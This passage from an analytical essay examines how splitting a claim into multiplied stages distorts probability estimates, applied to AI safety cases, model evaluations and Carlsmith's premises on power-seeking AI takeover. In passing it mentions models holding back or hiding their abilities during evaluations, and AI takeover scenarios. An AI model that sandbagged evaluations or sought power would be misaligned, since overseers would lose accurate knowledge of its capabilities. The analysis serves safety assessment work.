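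That conclusion is only partly right. The conditional probabilities must multiply to 90% whether or not the parts are independent, so they must average about 99.6%. Dependence affects the marginal probabilities. If the 24 parts were either all true or all false, each would have a marginal probability of 90%. The first conditional probability would also be 90%, and the other 23 would be 100%.

Someone with 10 percentage points of doubt about the whole claim has, on average, about 0.4 points of doubt about each of 24 parts, so 99.6% confidence in one part is not excessive. But few people can tell 99% from 99.6%. If an assessor uses whole percentages and gives every part the same figure, 99% for each part makes the total 79%, and 100% for each makes it 100%. The assessor has no way to express the correct total of 90%.

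Avoiding extreme probabilities can raise the combined probability as well as lower it. If six steps each have a true probability of 20%, the chance of all six is about 0.006%. An assessor who thinks 20% sounds too low and says 30% gets 0.07%, more than ten times too high. Avoiding extremes lowers the combined probability when the steps are more likely than the assessor is willing to say. This is usual in a safety case, because a developer would not submit one whose subclaims were probably false.

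### Small errors over many steps

An assessor with no ceiling can still be slightly too cautious at every step. Suppose each conditional probability is 2% too low relative to its true value, so that a true 90% becomes 88.2%. After 20 steps, the estimate for the whole claim is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of what it should be. A claim that deserves 90% comes out at 60%, even though the error in any single step would be hard to notice.

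Random errors build up much more slowly than a steady shortfall, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so small relative errors in the factors roughly add. The typical size of the sum of independent random errors grows with the square root of their number. A typical random error of 2% per step therefore becomes about 9% over 20 steps, compared with 33% for a steady 2% shortfall.

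This gives a test for when splitting improves accuracy. Measure all errors relative to the true value, and assume they are small. A direct estimate of the whole claim has a bias B, meaning an error that is the same every time, and a random error of typical size S. An estimate for one part has a bias b and a random error of typical size s. Over n parts the biases add up to nb, and the squared random errors add up to ns². The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the random error squared, so splitting is more accurate when

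n²b² + ns² < B² + S²

If nobody is biased, splitting a claim into n parts improves accuracy only if the random error in each part's estimate is smaller than S divided by the square root of n, where S is the typical error of a direct estimate. An assessor whose direct estimates are typically off by 20% gets a more accurate result from four parts if the estimate for each part is typically off by less than 10%. With 16 parts, each estimate must typically be off by less than 5%.

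Bias makes the limit much stricter. Suppose the direct estimate has a random error of 20% and no bias, and each part has a random error of 5% and a bias of 2%. The combined error is about 13% with four parts, 19% with seven, 21% with eight and 38% with 16, so splitting reduces the error only up to seven parts.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived an expression of this sort for random error and used the percentage change in that error to compare split estimates with direct ones. Critics of multiplying stages worry mainly about bias. If assessors are consistently too cautious, an analysis of random error alone will make long chains look better than they are.

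The calculation above also assumes that the error per part stays the same as the number of parts grows. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) calls a similar assumption in earlier analyses unreasonable and, for some quantities, mathematically impossible. When the paper let the errors change with the number of parts, splitting never helped in some cases, always helped in others, and sometimes helped only near a best number of parts.

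As someone divides a claim into a longer chain of subclaims, the probability of each subclaim gets closer to 100%, which leaves less room to overstate it. An assessor can overstate a true probability of 99.6% by at most 0.4 points but can easily understate it by five, so any large error must be an underestimate. Finer division can therefore turn random error into bias, which grows faster than random error as the number of subclaims increases.

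The 1997 analysis concerned a different kind of splitting, in which the forecaster divides the possibilities into separate cases and averages across them. For example, an assessor might think there is an 80% chance that the evaluation team was careful. If a careful team would reveal the capability 95% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time, the overall probability is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90

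Averaging does not compound errors the way multiplication does. If both the 95% and the 70% are 2% too low, the answer is also 2% too low, and the same would be true with 20 cases. An assessor who never gives more than 95% could still reach 95% overall. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which estimates made from separate cases were more accurate than direct estimates. Those results support dividing a question into cases, but they provide little evidence about multiplying a long list of requirements.

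### What the marginal probabilities leave open

Even an assessor who assigns the correct probability to every subclaim can get the wrong probability that all of them are true by multiplying the marginal probabilities. For example, if seven subclaims each have a 95% probability of being true, each is false in five of every 100 evaluations. If no two are false in the same evaluation, 35 evaluations have a false subclaim and 65 have none. If all seven are false in the same five evaluations, 95 have none. So the probability that all seven are true can be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

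These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n claims with marginal probabilities a₁ to aₙ, they are

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest of a₁ to aₙ

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give a short proof for two claims. The probability that at least one of A and B is true is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and it cannot exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. It also cannot exceed P(A) or P(B), because both must be true for the combination to be true. Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow these limits without knowing something about how the claims depend on each other.

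| Subclaims at 95% each | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 14 | 30% | 49% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

The marginal probabilities of 20 subclaims barely restrict the probability of the overall claim. If an assessor reports only those 20 numbers, the board cannot tell a hopeless case from a strong one.

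Multiplying is often described as a neutral choice, but for a handful of confident claims it gives a number close to the lowest possible. Two claims at 95% have a joint probability of 90.25% if they are independent, and it can fall only to 90% but rise to 95%. Ferson and colleagues describe a formula that uses the correlation r between two claims with probabilities a and b:

P(A and B) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

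A correlation of 0.5 raises the joint probability of the two claims to 92.6%. The correlation cannot go below about −0.05 here, because claims that are each false only 5% of the time must usually be true together.

Knowing the direction of the dependence narrows the range. If the truth of earlier subclaims never makes a later one less likely, the product is the lowest possible total, so seven subclaims give between 70% and 95%. Shared causes, such as a careful team, are a reason to expect this in AI evaluations. Trade-offs can have the opposite effect. A team with ten weeks for an evaluation might spend eight building realistic tasks and have little time left to get the model's best performance. If that were typical, the product would be too high.

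The bounds also apply to the assessor who gave five conditions 90% each. If those were marginal probabilities, the probability that all five hold could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The original estimate of 90% is possible only if the five conditions always fail together. Implausibly, every evaluation with badly chosen tasks would also need to have a misplaced pass mark, an unrealistic set-up, poor effort by the evaluators and a model that held back. Dependence can justify a total well above the 59% that independence gives, but to defend the full 90% the assessor also has to raise the estimates for the conditions.

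### Parts that the conclusion does not need

All these calculations assume that the conclusion requires every part on the list. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put here in terms of an AI evaluation, shows how much a wrong list can matter. An assessor has four claims:

- The pass mark is right (10/11, or 91%).
- Automated runs would have revealed the capability (9/11, or 82%).
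- Trials with human users would have revealed it (9/11, or 82%).
- The developer will publish the results on time (7/11, or 64%).

The conclusion is that the pass mark is right and that at least one of the two kinds of test would have revealed the capability. The doubts about all four claims add up to 9/11, so the guaranteed confidence in the conclusion is only 2/11, or 18%. But the claim about prompt publication is irrelevant to the conclusion, and without it the doubts add up to 5/11 and the guaranteed confidence rises to 6/11, or 55%.

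The two kinds of test are also substitutes, so the conclusion still holds if one of them is inadequate. A refined version of the rule gives half weight to the doubt about each test, which lowers the total doubt to 3/11 and raises the guaranteed confidence to 73%. The evidence is the same throughout. If the claims are independent, the correct probability of the conclusion is 88%, whereas multiplying all four numbers gives 39%.

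A model can also be harmless even though its test was flawed, and the difference this makes can be large. Suppose an assessor has seen a model's low score and gives 59% to the five conditions that would make the score conclusive. If other knowledge, such as the weakness of similar models, makes the model 50% likely to be harmless in the remaining 41% of cases, the probability that it lacks the capability is

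0.59 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.795

Barrett and colleagues describe confidence both as belief in the top claim, which is 80% in this example, and as the probability that the argument adequately supports that claim, which is the product, 59%. A regulator checking whether a developer has proved its case might reasonably want the 59%, but a board estimating the chance of harm needs the 80%.

Models of attacks can also include steps the attack does not require. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides cyberattacks into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, and asks experts how likely each tactic is to succeed. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not capture tactics that help an attacker but are not strictly required.

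Disabling an alarm might be one of these. Suppose an attacker disables the alarm half the time, and the attack then works 60% of the time, compared with 40% when the alarm is on. The attack's overall chance of success is 50%. Someone who treats disabling the alarm as a required step multiplies 50% by 60% and gets 30%.

Leaving out alternative routes has the same effect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) deals with this by letting a stage of an attack have several routes, any of which can complete it. If two independent routes have a 30% and a 40% chance of success, both fail 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6), so the attacker completes the stage 58% of the time. An analyst who considered only the likelier route would estimate 40%.

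### Splitting the safety claim or splitting the attack

The same mistake can make a model look more dangerous or less dangerous, depending on what the assessor splits. Suppose the correct probability is 90% for the claim that nobody will use a certain AI model to black out a certain power company's network this year.

One assessor lists five ways into the network: staff email, remote logins, a supplier's software, an outdated website and a bribed employee. The network is safe only if attackers fail at all five. For a 90% chance of that, the probability that they fail at each one, given that they failed at those before it, has to average about 98%. The assessor is uncomfortable with such a high number and says 95% each time, which gives a 77% chance that the network stays safe.

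Another assessor lists five things an attacker would have to do: get in, take over an administrator's account, cross into the control network, work out how the equipment operates, and shut it down before anyone intervenes. The correct chance of a blackout is 10%, so the probabilities of these steps have to average about 63%. This assessor also estimates about three points too low, giving each step 60%. Multiplying the five estimates gives an 8% chance of a blackout, and so a 92% chance that the network stays safe.

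Working from the same evidence, both assessors made errors of about three percentage points at each of five steps. One estimated the risk of a blackout at 23% and the other at 8%.

Restating either list in terms of the opposite outcome, as Carlsmith did with his premises, leaves the total unchanged. The five ways in become five chances of success at 5% each, and the five attack steps become five barriers, any one of which is enough to stop the attack. The table shows all four versions, with each probability conditional on the attack's outcome not already being decided.

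| What the assessor lists | Correct average | Stated figure | Resulting confidence in safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five ways in that must all stay closed | 98% | 95% | 77% |
| Five ways in, any of which would be enough | 2% | 5% | 77% |
| Five attack steps that must all succeed | 63% | 60% | 92% |
| Five barriers, any of which would be enough | 37% | 40% | 92% |

Every stated figure is closer to 50% than it should be. This lowers confidence in safety when every item on the list must hold, and raises it when one success is enough. If the assessors had been overconfident instead, both effects would reverse. Someone who gave each attack step a 66% chance of success would put the risk of a blackout at 12.5% and confidence in safety at 87.5%.

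Inability arguments divide the safety claim, but published models of AI misuse often divide the attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates yearly risk by multiplying the number of attacks, the probability that an attack gets through every stage, and the harm from a successful attack. It defines each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded, so multiplying these probabilities follows the chain rule. But if analysts set the probability of each of 20 stages 2% too low, they would underestimate expected casualties by a third. A team that is too reluctant to assign high probabilities could therefore find the same model too dangerous with an inability argument and acceptable with an attack model.

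Comparisons over time are less vulnerable to this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes watching for a steady rise in the estimates for particular stages of a biological attack. If analysts set a stage's probability 2% too low every year, the error cancels when they compare years, and a rise from 40% to 60% at one stage still raises the overall estimate by half. The comparison works only if they keep the same list of stages. If they divide the attack into more stages the following year and still set each one 2% too low, the estimated risk will fall even though the model is no safer.

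## Whether conditional estimates solve the problem

In principle, Yudkowsky's most important objection can be answered simply by multiplying conditional probabilities instead of marginal ones. In practice, someone has to estimate those probabilities by imagining that several uncertain things have already turned out well and then judging the next one. How much poor estimates affect the result depends on how closely the subclaims are linked.

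### Six stages with one success rate

Suppose a candidate has to pass six stages and has the same unknown chance p of passing each. This chance might depend on how good a campaigner the candidate is. Before the first stage, every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely (a uniform prior). The chance of passing any one stage, judged on its own, is therefore the average value of p, or 1/2.

For a given p, the chance of passing all six is p⁶. Averaging over the possible values of p gives

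P(all six) = ∫₀¹ p⁶ dp = 1/7

or about 14%. Multiplying six marginal probabilities of 1/2 gives 1/64, or 1.6%, which is nine times too low.

Each success is evidence that p is high. After k successes the chance of another is (k + 1)/(k + 2), so the conditional probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, and their product is again 1/7. A candidate who has passed four stages has a 5/6 × 6/7 = 5/7 (71%) chance of passing the last two.

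At the same point in Silver's six stages, prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance, while Silver's figures implied 25%. The uniform prior's estimate is close to the markets' only by luck, because the prior is an illustration that keeps the arithmetic simple, and the bettors knew much more about Trump than how many stages he had passed. Other priors that also put the chance of passing the first stage at 50% give quite different answers.

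| Earlier knowledge of the success rate | All six stages | Last two, after four successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14% | 71% |
| Equivalent to seeing one success and one failure | 8% | 58% |
| Equivalent to seeing nine of each | 2.8% | 35% |
| Certainty that it is 50% | 1.6% | 25% |

Silver's 25% would suit a forecaster who learned nothing about Trump's strength from watching him win four times.

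A shared success rate matters less when each subclaim is already likely. For example, if five subclaims share a success rate p with prior density 9p⁸, each has a marginal probability of 90%. The probability that all five are true is then 9/14, or 64%, compared with 59% if they are independent. Much stronger dependence is possible, but it can't raise the joint probability ninefold from 59%.

### Imagining a success and seeing one

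Yudkowsky thought that even people who know the chain rule change their minds too little when they only imagine a surprise. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested a very similar idea by asking 60 students about the 1992 US presidential election. One group saw whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a swing state, then estimated the chance of the same result in another. A second group only supposed the first result, and a third estimated the chance for the second state without being given a result for the first.

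The average estimate was 64% among students who saw a result, 53% among those who supposed one and 51% among those who had none. Seeing a result raised the average by 13 points. Supposing one raised it by two points, which could easily be chance. The two states matched in 60% of the pairs. The students who supposed a result were about as accurate as someone who answered 50% every time.

The same researchers ran two experiments with packs of cards. Each card showed an animal and a coloured square. Students either saw one half of a card or supposed what was on it, then estimated what was on the other half. Supposing was less accurate both times, with average errors of 16 points against 9 in one experiment and 21 against 13 in the other. But in the first card experiment, the students who supposed gave more extreme answers than those who saw. Supposing therefore made people less accurate in all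 three of the researchers' experiments but made their answers more moderate in only two of them.

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) reports a larger test with 450 people. A computer chose one of two bags containing known mixtures of blue and orange balls, then drew a ball from it. People who saw the ball's colour and estimated the probability that it came from a given bag were off by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with about 11 for people who had to imagine that the ball was a particular colour.

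Both groups updated too little, and people who imagined the colour updated even less than those who saw it. Based on the researchers' fitted slopes, evidence that should raise a belief from 50% to 90% would raise it to about 84% if people saw it and 80% if they imagined it. Practice did not help, and the error from imagining a single colour grew slightly over the ten rounds.

Small shortfalls of this kind add up over a chain. If a forecaster makes only half of each update in the uniform example, their estimate of the chance of passing all six stages is 5.4% instead of 14%. No participant in either study was asked to imagine several successes in a row, as a forecaster must for the later stages, so the size of the shortfall in a real chain is unknown.

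### Updating towards other people's views

Conditional estimates are even harder to make when the truth of earlier premises suggests that someone else understands the subject better. Suppose a person who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely sees three of Carlsmith's premises come true. This person should start to trust the people who expected them, even without understanding their reasoning. But people have difficulty working out in advance what they would believe based on reasoning they do not share.

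The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Among the five reviewers tabulated earlier, 14 of the 15 pairs of premises are positively correlated, and the other pair's correlation is close to zero. The correlation between the premise that safe systems are much harder to build and the premise that the damage grows until humanity loses power is 0.86. Someone who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly has a reason to rate both highly.

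An outsider might think each of the five is equally likely to have the right probabilities. This outsider should multiply each person's six answers together and average the five products, which gives 18%. Averaging the answers to each premise first and then multiplying the six averages gives 10%. That is too low because, as premises come true, the outsider should give more weight to Lifland and Kokotajlo, who rated them as likely. For example, the average answer for the fourth premise is 70%, but the outsider should raise it to 80% once the first three have come true. The fifth should rise from 61% to 77% once the first four have.

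The correlations themselves are very weak evidence that anyone made a mistake. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists only 12 such reviewers, and one person who gives high answers throughout can raise all 15 correlations. The correlations also measure how reviewers differ from each other, so the same pattern could appear even if every reviewer had conditioned perfectly.

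A later group of 21 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, did not fit the pattern. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three, including 5% for the fifth, compared with his 40%. So a general tendency to worry about AI does not explain all the answers.

### Whether the fault lies in the rule

Defenders of splitting reply that the chain rule is a theorem, so any error must come from using it carelessly. A commenter on Davis's dialogue, *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter still accepted Yudkowsky's points about missing routes and weak conditioning.

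This identifies the fault correctly but doesn't make it easy to avoid. People in the experiments who were explicitly told to suppose a result still made larger errors than people who saw the result. This supports Harms's point that labelling an estimate conditional is not enough.

The commenter also pointed out that a run of successes can be a reason to doubt the next one. People should become less confident that a developer will prevent a fourth problem if the developer fixed the first three only after they appeared, and more confident if the developer prevented all three. To condition properly, an assessor has to know how the earlier subclaims came to be true.

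### After one low score

In an inability argument, the reason for a low score matters in the same way. Suppose a model scores below the pass mark at finding software flaws, and the next subclaim is that it would also score below the mark at exploiting them. The first low score makes a second more likely because the model may lack the ability that both tests require, or because the evaluators may have failed to draw it out and may fail again.

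An assessor might start out 70% confident that the model lacks the ability and, separately, 80% confident that the evaluators know how to elicit the model's best performance. A model without the ability always scores low. A model with it scores low 5% of the time if the evaluators do their job well and 80% if they do it badly. The two tests are otherwise independent.

| Evidence | Confidence that the model lacks the ability |
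| --- | --- |
| No test | 70% |
| One low score | 92.1% |
| Two low scores from the same team | 94.7% |
| Two low scores from teams whose quality is independent | 98.3% |
| One low score, and certainty that the team did its job well | 97.9% |

The first low score raises the chance of another from the same team from 76% to 97%. But the second low score adds less than three percentage points to confidence that the model lacks the ability, because a team that elicited poorly the first time would probably get a low score again. On these figures, a single well-elicited test is stronger evidence than two tests by a team of unknown quality. An assessor who conditions correctly on the first low score can be almost certain of the second and still have real doubts about what the model can do, so it matters a great deal whether the next subclaim is about the model's recorded score or its ability.

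If the assessor then discovers that elicitation was poor, every result that relied on the same methods becomes doubtful. In the cyber template, that could include the scores for both finding and exploiting flaws. Trials with human users might be less affected, because the users write their own prompts. Poor elicitation is not direct evidence about whether the tasks resemble real attacks or whether the developer has listed the right risk models, although it might suggest that the team was careless about those too.

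An assessor who assigns a 90% probability to each of four side-claims about elicitation and multiplies the probabilities gets 66%. But if one team used one method throughout, the side-claims may be either all true or all false, and the right figure could be close to 90%.

### A careful or careless team

A careless team would be a shared cause for all five conditions in the earlier example, where each had a marginal probability of 90%. Suppose 80% of teams are careful, and satisfy each condition 99% of the time, while the remaining 20% satisfy each condition 54% of the time. Apart from this, the conditions are independent. Each one then has a marginal probability of 90%, as before:

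0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.54 = 0.90

If the first condition is true, the team is more likely to be careful, so the probability of the second rises to 93.6%. The remaining conditional probabilities are 95.9%, 97.2% and 98.0%, and multiplying all five probabilities gives 77%. That is well above the 59% for independent conditions, but still below the 90% that the assessor originally gave the whole claim.

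Finding that a condition is false changes the next estimate much more than finding that it is true. If the first condition is false, there is a 92% chance that the team was careless, and the probability of the next condition falls from 90% to 58%. An assessor who makes only half of each upward update estimates a 68% chance that all five conditions are true, instead of 77%.

### What good conditioning cannot fix

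Good conditioning makes the ceiling on stated confidence a bigger problem. As an assessor conditions on more successes, the correct estimates rise into a range that many people avoid. The last three conditional probabilities in the example are above 95%, and an assessor who never goes above 95% gets a total of 72% instead of 77%.

Each step also adds another claim that the assessor has to imagine being true. In the cyber template, an assessor who follows one branch to the bottom has to judge the last of its 18 claims assuming the other 17 are true. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised this difficulty about Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which had about 30 probabilities. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the early steps, getting a person frozen and keeping them frozen, would go well. The commenter thought that if they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as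 cryonics having become a large and successful industry. In that case someone would also be more likely to develop revival technology. The commenter doubted that anyone could look for such explanations at every step and adjust all the later numbers to match.

Conditional estimates also leave out other routes to the same outcome, because the chain rule gives only the probability that every premise is true. Six premises can be true or false in 64 combinations, and the chain covers one. Carlsmith thought that few of the other combinations mattered in his case, because any takeover of the kind he described would make his last three premises true, and the first one claimed little. That left mainly the premises about incentives and difficulty. A takeover could happen even if those were false, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity or deployed one by accident.

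For an inability argument, the main missing route is that the model is harmless even though its evaluation was flawed. The estimate for that route must also be conditional, because the assessor cannot rely on a low score from a flawed evaluation in the usual way.

### Estimating the shared cause

The careful-team example suggests an easier way to condition. Instead of imagining four successes and judging the fifth, the assessor can estimate how likely the team is to be careful and how well each kind of team would do:

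0.80 × 0.99⁵ + 0.20 × 0.54⁵ = 0.77

The assessor then has to imagine only one thing at a time, and the updates follow from the calculation. A reviewer can also use the calculation to decide what to investigate. Raising the share of careful teams from 80% to 90% raises the total to 86%, so evidence about the team's methods would be very useful. The ceiling is still a problem, because the total falls to 63% if the assessor won't give a careful team more than 95% on any condition.

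*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) does the same thing on a larger scale with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show what depends on what. Its example is software testing, where testers rely on an oracle, which is whatever tells them whether the software's output is right. Nobody checks the oracle directly, so its quality plays much the same role as the quality of elicitation in an AI evaluation.

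They report that faulty software passes its tests 33% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the testers first make sure that the specification is easy to test against. The first figure is inconsistent with their printed inputs, which never give faulty software more than a 30% chance of passing. The correct results for those inputs are about 14% and 8%. Their advice still holds, because checking something that affects the hidden cause prevents nearly half of the false passes. But the error shows that a mistake can go unnoticed in a network even if it would be obvious in a short chain of numbers.

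### Checking the estimates against each other

Assessors can also estimate the subclaims in a different order. In the first example of the chain rule, good tasks and thorough testing had a joint probability of 76.5%. Thorough testing alone had a probability of 80%, so the probability of good tasks given thorough testing must be 76.5/80, or 95.6%. An assessor who instead gives 90%, the marginal probability of good tasks, has treated the two claims as dependent in one order and independent in the other.

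This check takes little effort, but it detects contradictions rather than bias. Someone who ignores the link between the subclaims in both directions gets 72% either way and passes.

Assessors could also imagine a subclaim being true and being false, side by side. When Aina and colleagues had people consider both colours of ball together, the extra error from imagining disappeared if the two colours were equally informative, but the comparison did not help if one was more informative. The two possible outcomes of a safety subclaim are usually unequally informative. In the careful-team example, a success moves the next estimate by less than four points and a failure moves it by 32.

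It also helps to estimate the whole claim separately and compare it with the product. *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) reports data that allow this comparison, although the study had a different purpose. The researchers briefly showed 45 students sets of 20 coloured shapes. The students estimated, for example, the share of shapes that were red, the share of the red shapes that were square, and the share of all shapes that were red squares. Multiplying the average answers to the first two questions gives an indirect estimate of the third.

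| True share | Direct estimate | Estimate by multiplying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 19% | 11% |
| 40% | 50% | 37% |
| 80% | 80% | 71% |

Multiplying did better for the two smaller shares, and the direct estimate did better for the largest. A simple average of the two would have been within five points every time. Safety cases depend on high probabilities, where multiplying gave too low an answer, but counting shapes in two steps is very different from judging an AI evaluation.

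Averaging also discards useful information. Suppose a direct estimate gives 90% and the product of the parts gives 77%. Out of 100 similar evaluations, the first implies 10 failures and the second 23. The assessor can try to describe the 13 extra failures and say which condition each would violate. If they are easy to describe, the assessor probably overlooked them in the direct estimate and should lower it. If the assessor can't think of any, the estimates for the parts are probably too low.

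The comparison works only if the two estimates are separate. Carlsmith deliberately kept his short and long versions consistent, so their agreement showed little. A developer could avoid this by asking one assessor for the whole and another for the parts, before either sees the other's answer. With a group, the developer would need to multiply each member's estimates together before pooling the results. The superforecasters' median answers to Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 0.2%, but the group's figure for all six together was 1%. The medians for different premises can come from different people, so this gap does not show that any individual forecaster was inconsistent.

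## Experiments on judging a claim whole and in parts

Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, but few of their experiments asked people to do what an assessor does with a safety case. Some experiments had participants judge a combination of events directly, and others had them read a list of causes and then give a single number. Fewer studies collected a probability for each required part, so that the product could be compared with the truth. The data on coloured shapes from Zhao, Shah and Osherson allow this comparison.

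### Seven draws from a bag

People can overestimate the chance that several requirements will all be met, even when they know the odds of each. In Bar-Hillel (1973), *On the subjective probability of compound events*, participants chose between pairs of gambles. One gamble paid out if a single marble drawn from a half-red bag was red. Another paid out only if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time. Most people preferred the second gamble, although its chance of winning was 48% (0.9⁷) and the single draw's was 50%.

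People made the opposite mistake when a gamble required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. That gamble wins 52% of the time, but most preferred the 50% gamble.

Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a combined event stay too close to the probability of a single component. If an assessor thinks each of seven independent side-claims is 90% likely, the chance that all seven hold is about 48%. An assessor who then judged the argument as a whole and gave it much more than that would be making the same mistake.

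The gambles do not show how large the mistake is. Someone who prefers a 48% chance to a 50% chance may be overestimating the 48% chance by only two or three points. The draws were independent and the participants knew the probability of each one, so multiplying the probabilities was sure to give the right answer. Someone assessing an AI model doesn't know the probability of each subclaim and can't assume that the subclaims are independent.

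Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination, to 142 students, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

They also asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, mostly professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, so the estimate for the more specific event was over three times as high.

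This fits what the forecaster told Carlsmith, that splitting a dramatic scenario into steps brings the estimate down. But the analysts were asked to judge each scenario only as a whole, not step by step. We also can't tell from their answers whether 0.47% was too high or 0.14% too low. A detailed story of how an attack might unfold could make a model seem more dangerous than a bare question would, and a detailed account of why the model is harmless might make it seem safer.

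### Causes left off a list

Engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) tested how much people's judgements depend on which causes the diagram shows.

One experiment used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The tree had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches. Other participants did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. Experienced garage mechanics raised it by only about half as much as they should have.

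Adding detail to the whole tree had little effect. But people thought a branch accounted for more of the failures when it was presented as two branches.

These results support the view that splitting a claim reveals hidden doubts. If a safety case leaves out the side-claim that the evaluators brought out the model's full capabilities, readers may not make up for the omission, even if they know about the problem. But the participants divided cars that had already failed among possible causes and never estimated how likely a car was to fail, so the experiment can't show that a longer list of causes makes failure itself seem more likely.

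Russo and Kolzow considered three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). The missing causes may not come to mind, readers may be unsure which causes belong under which heading, or they may trust the diagram's author to have listed everything important. Trusting the author is reasonable if the author is careful and has no reason to leave anything out, but a developer seeking approval for a release has such a reason.

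### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a general explanation of why descriptions matter. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

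P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description usually increases its support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then in a later version of the theory

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose an assessor gives nine units of support to "the evaluation would have revealed the capability" and one to "the evaluation would have missed it". The assessor's confidence in the evaluation is 9/10, or 90%. A colleague then replaces the second description with a list of five ways the evaluation could have missed the capability, and its support rises to two units. Confidence falls to 9/11, or 82%. If the colleague had instead listed several ways the evaluation could have revealed the capability, confidence would have risen.

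The formula also implies that a person's probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to 100%, as they did in Carlsmith's reversed argument.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death was due to various causes. Some judged a broad category of causes, and others judged its parts.

| Category | Judged as a whole | Sum of its parts |
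| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural causes (heart disease, cancer, other) | 58% | 73% |
| Unnatural causes (accident, homicide, other) | 32% | 53% |

In both rows, the parts add up to more than the whole, a pattern called subadditivity. More than 90% of US deaths at the time were natural, so splitting moved the first estimate towards the truth and the second away from it. An assessor who adds separate estimates for several causes of failure will probably get a higher total than one who estimates the chance of failure directly, but the higher total isn't necessarily more accurate.

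Unpacking can also lower an estimate. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) compared lists of typical and atypical examples. People rated death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" as less likely than death from "disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. People seem to have focused too much on the named diseases, which are uncommon causes of death, and too little on the rest.

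This contradicts the first inequality in the theory. It also means that a longer list of possible failures will not always make readers more cautious. If a safety case for a weak model listed only exotic failures, such as the model hiding its abilities, readers might become more confident than if it had just said that the evaluation could be wrong.

### The pull towards equal shares

The number of outcomes on a list can by itself affect how probable people judge each one to be. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability, called an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a plan to replicate earlier work on the effect, gives an example about next week's weather. Asking whether Sunday will be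 hotter than every other day suggests two outcomes and a starting point of 1/2, while asking which day will be hottest suggests seven outcomes and a starting point of 1/7.

Fox and Clemen found this dependence on the list in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. The usual explanations of the fault-tree results could not fully account for it. Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition-Edit-Count*, found that how events are grouped and small changes in wording also affect people's judgments of conditional probability.

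None of these experiments involved multiplying the probabilities of necessary steps. Listed causes of failure share one total, whereas each necessary step gets its own probability, and the assessor then multiplies them all. The same tendency towards equal shares would affect the two kinds of estimate very differently.

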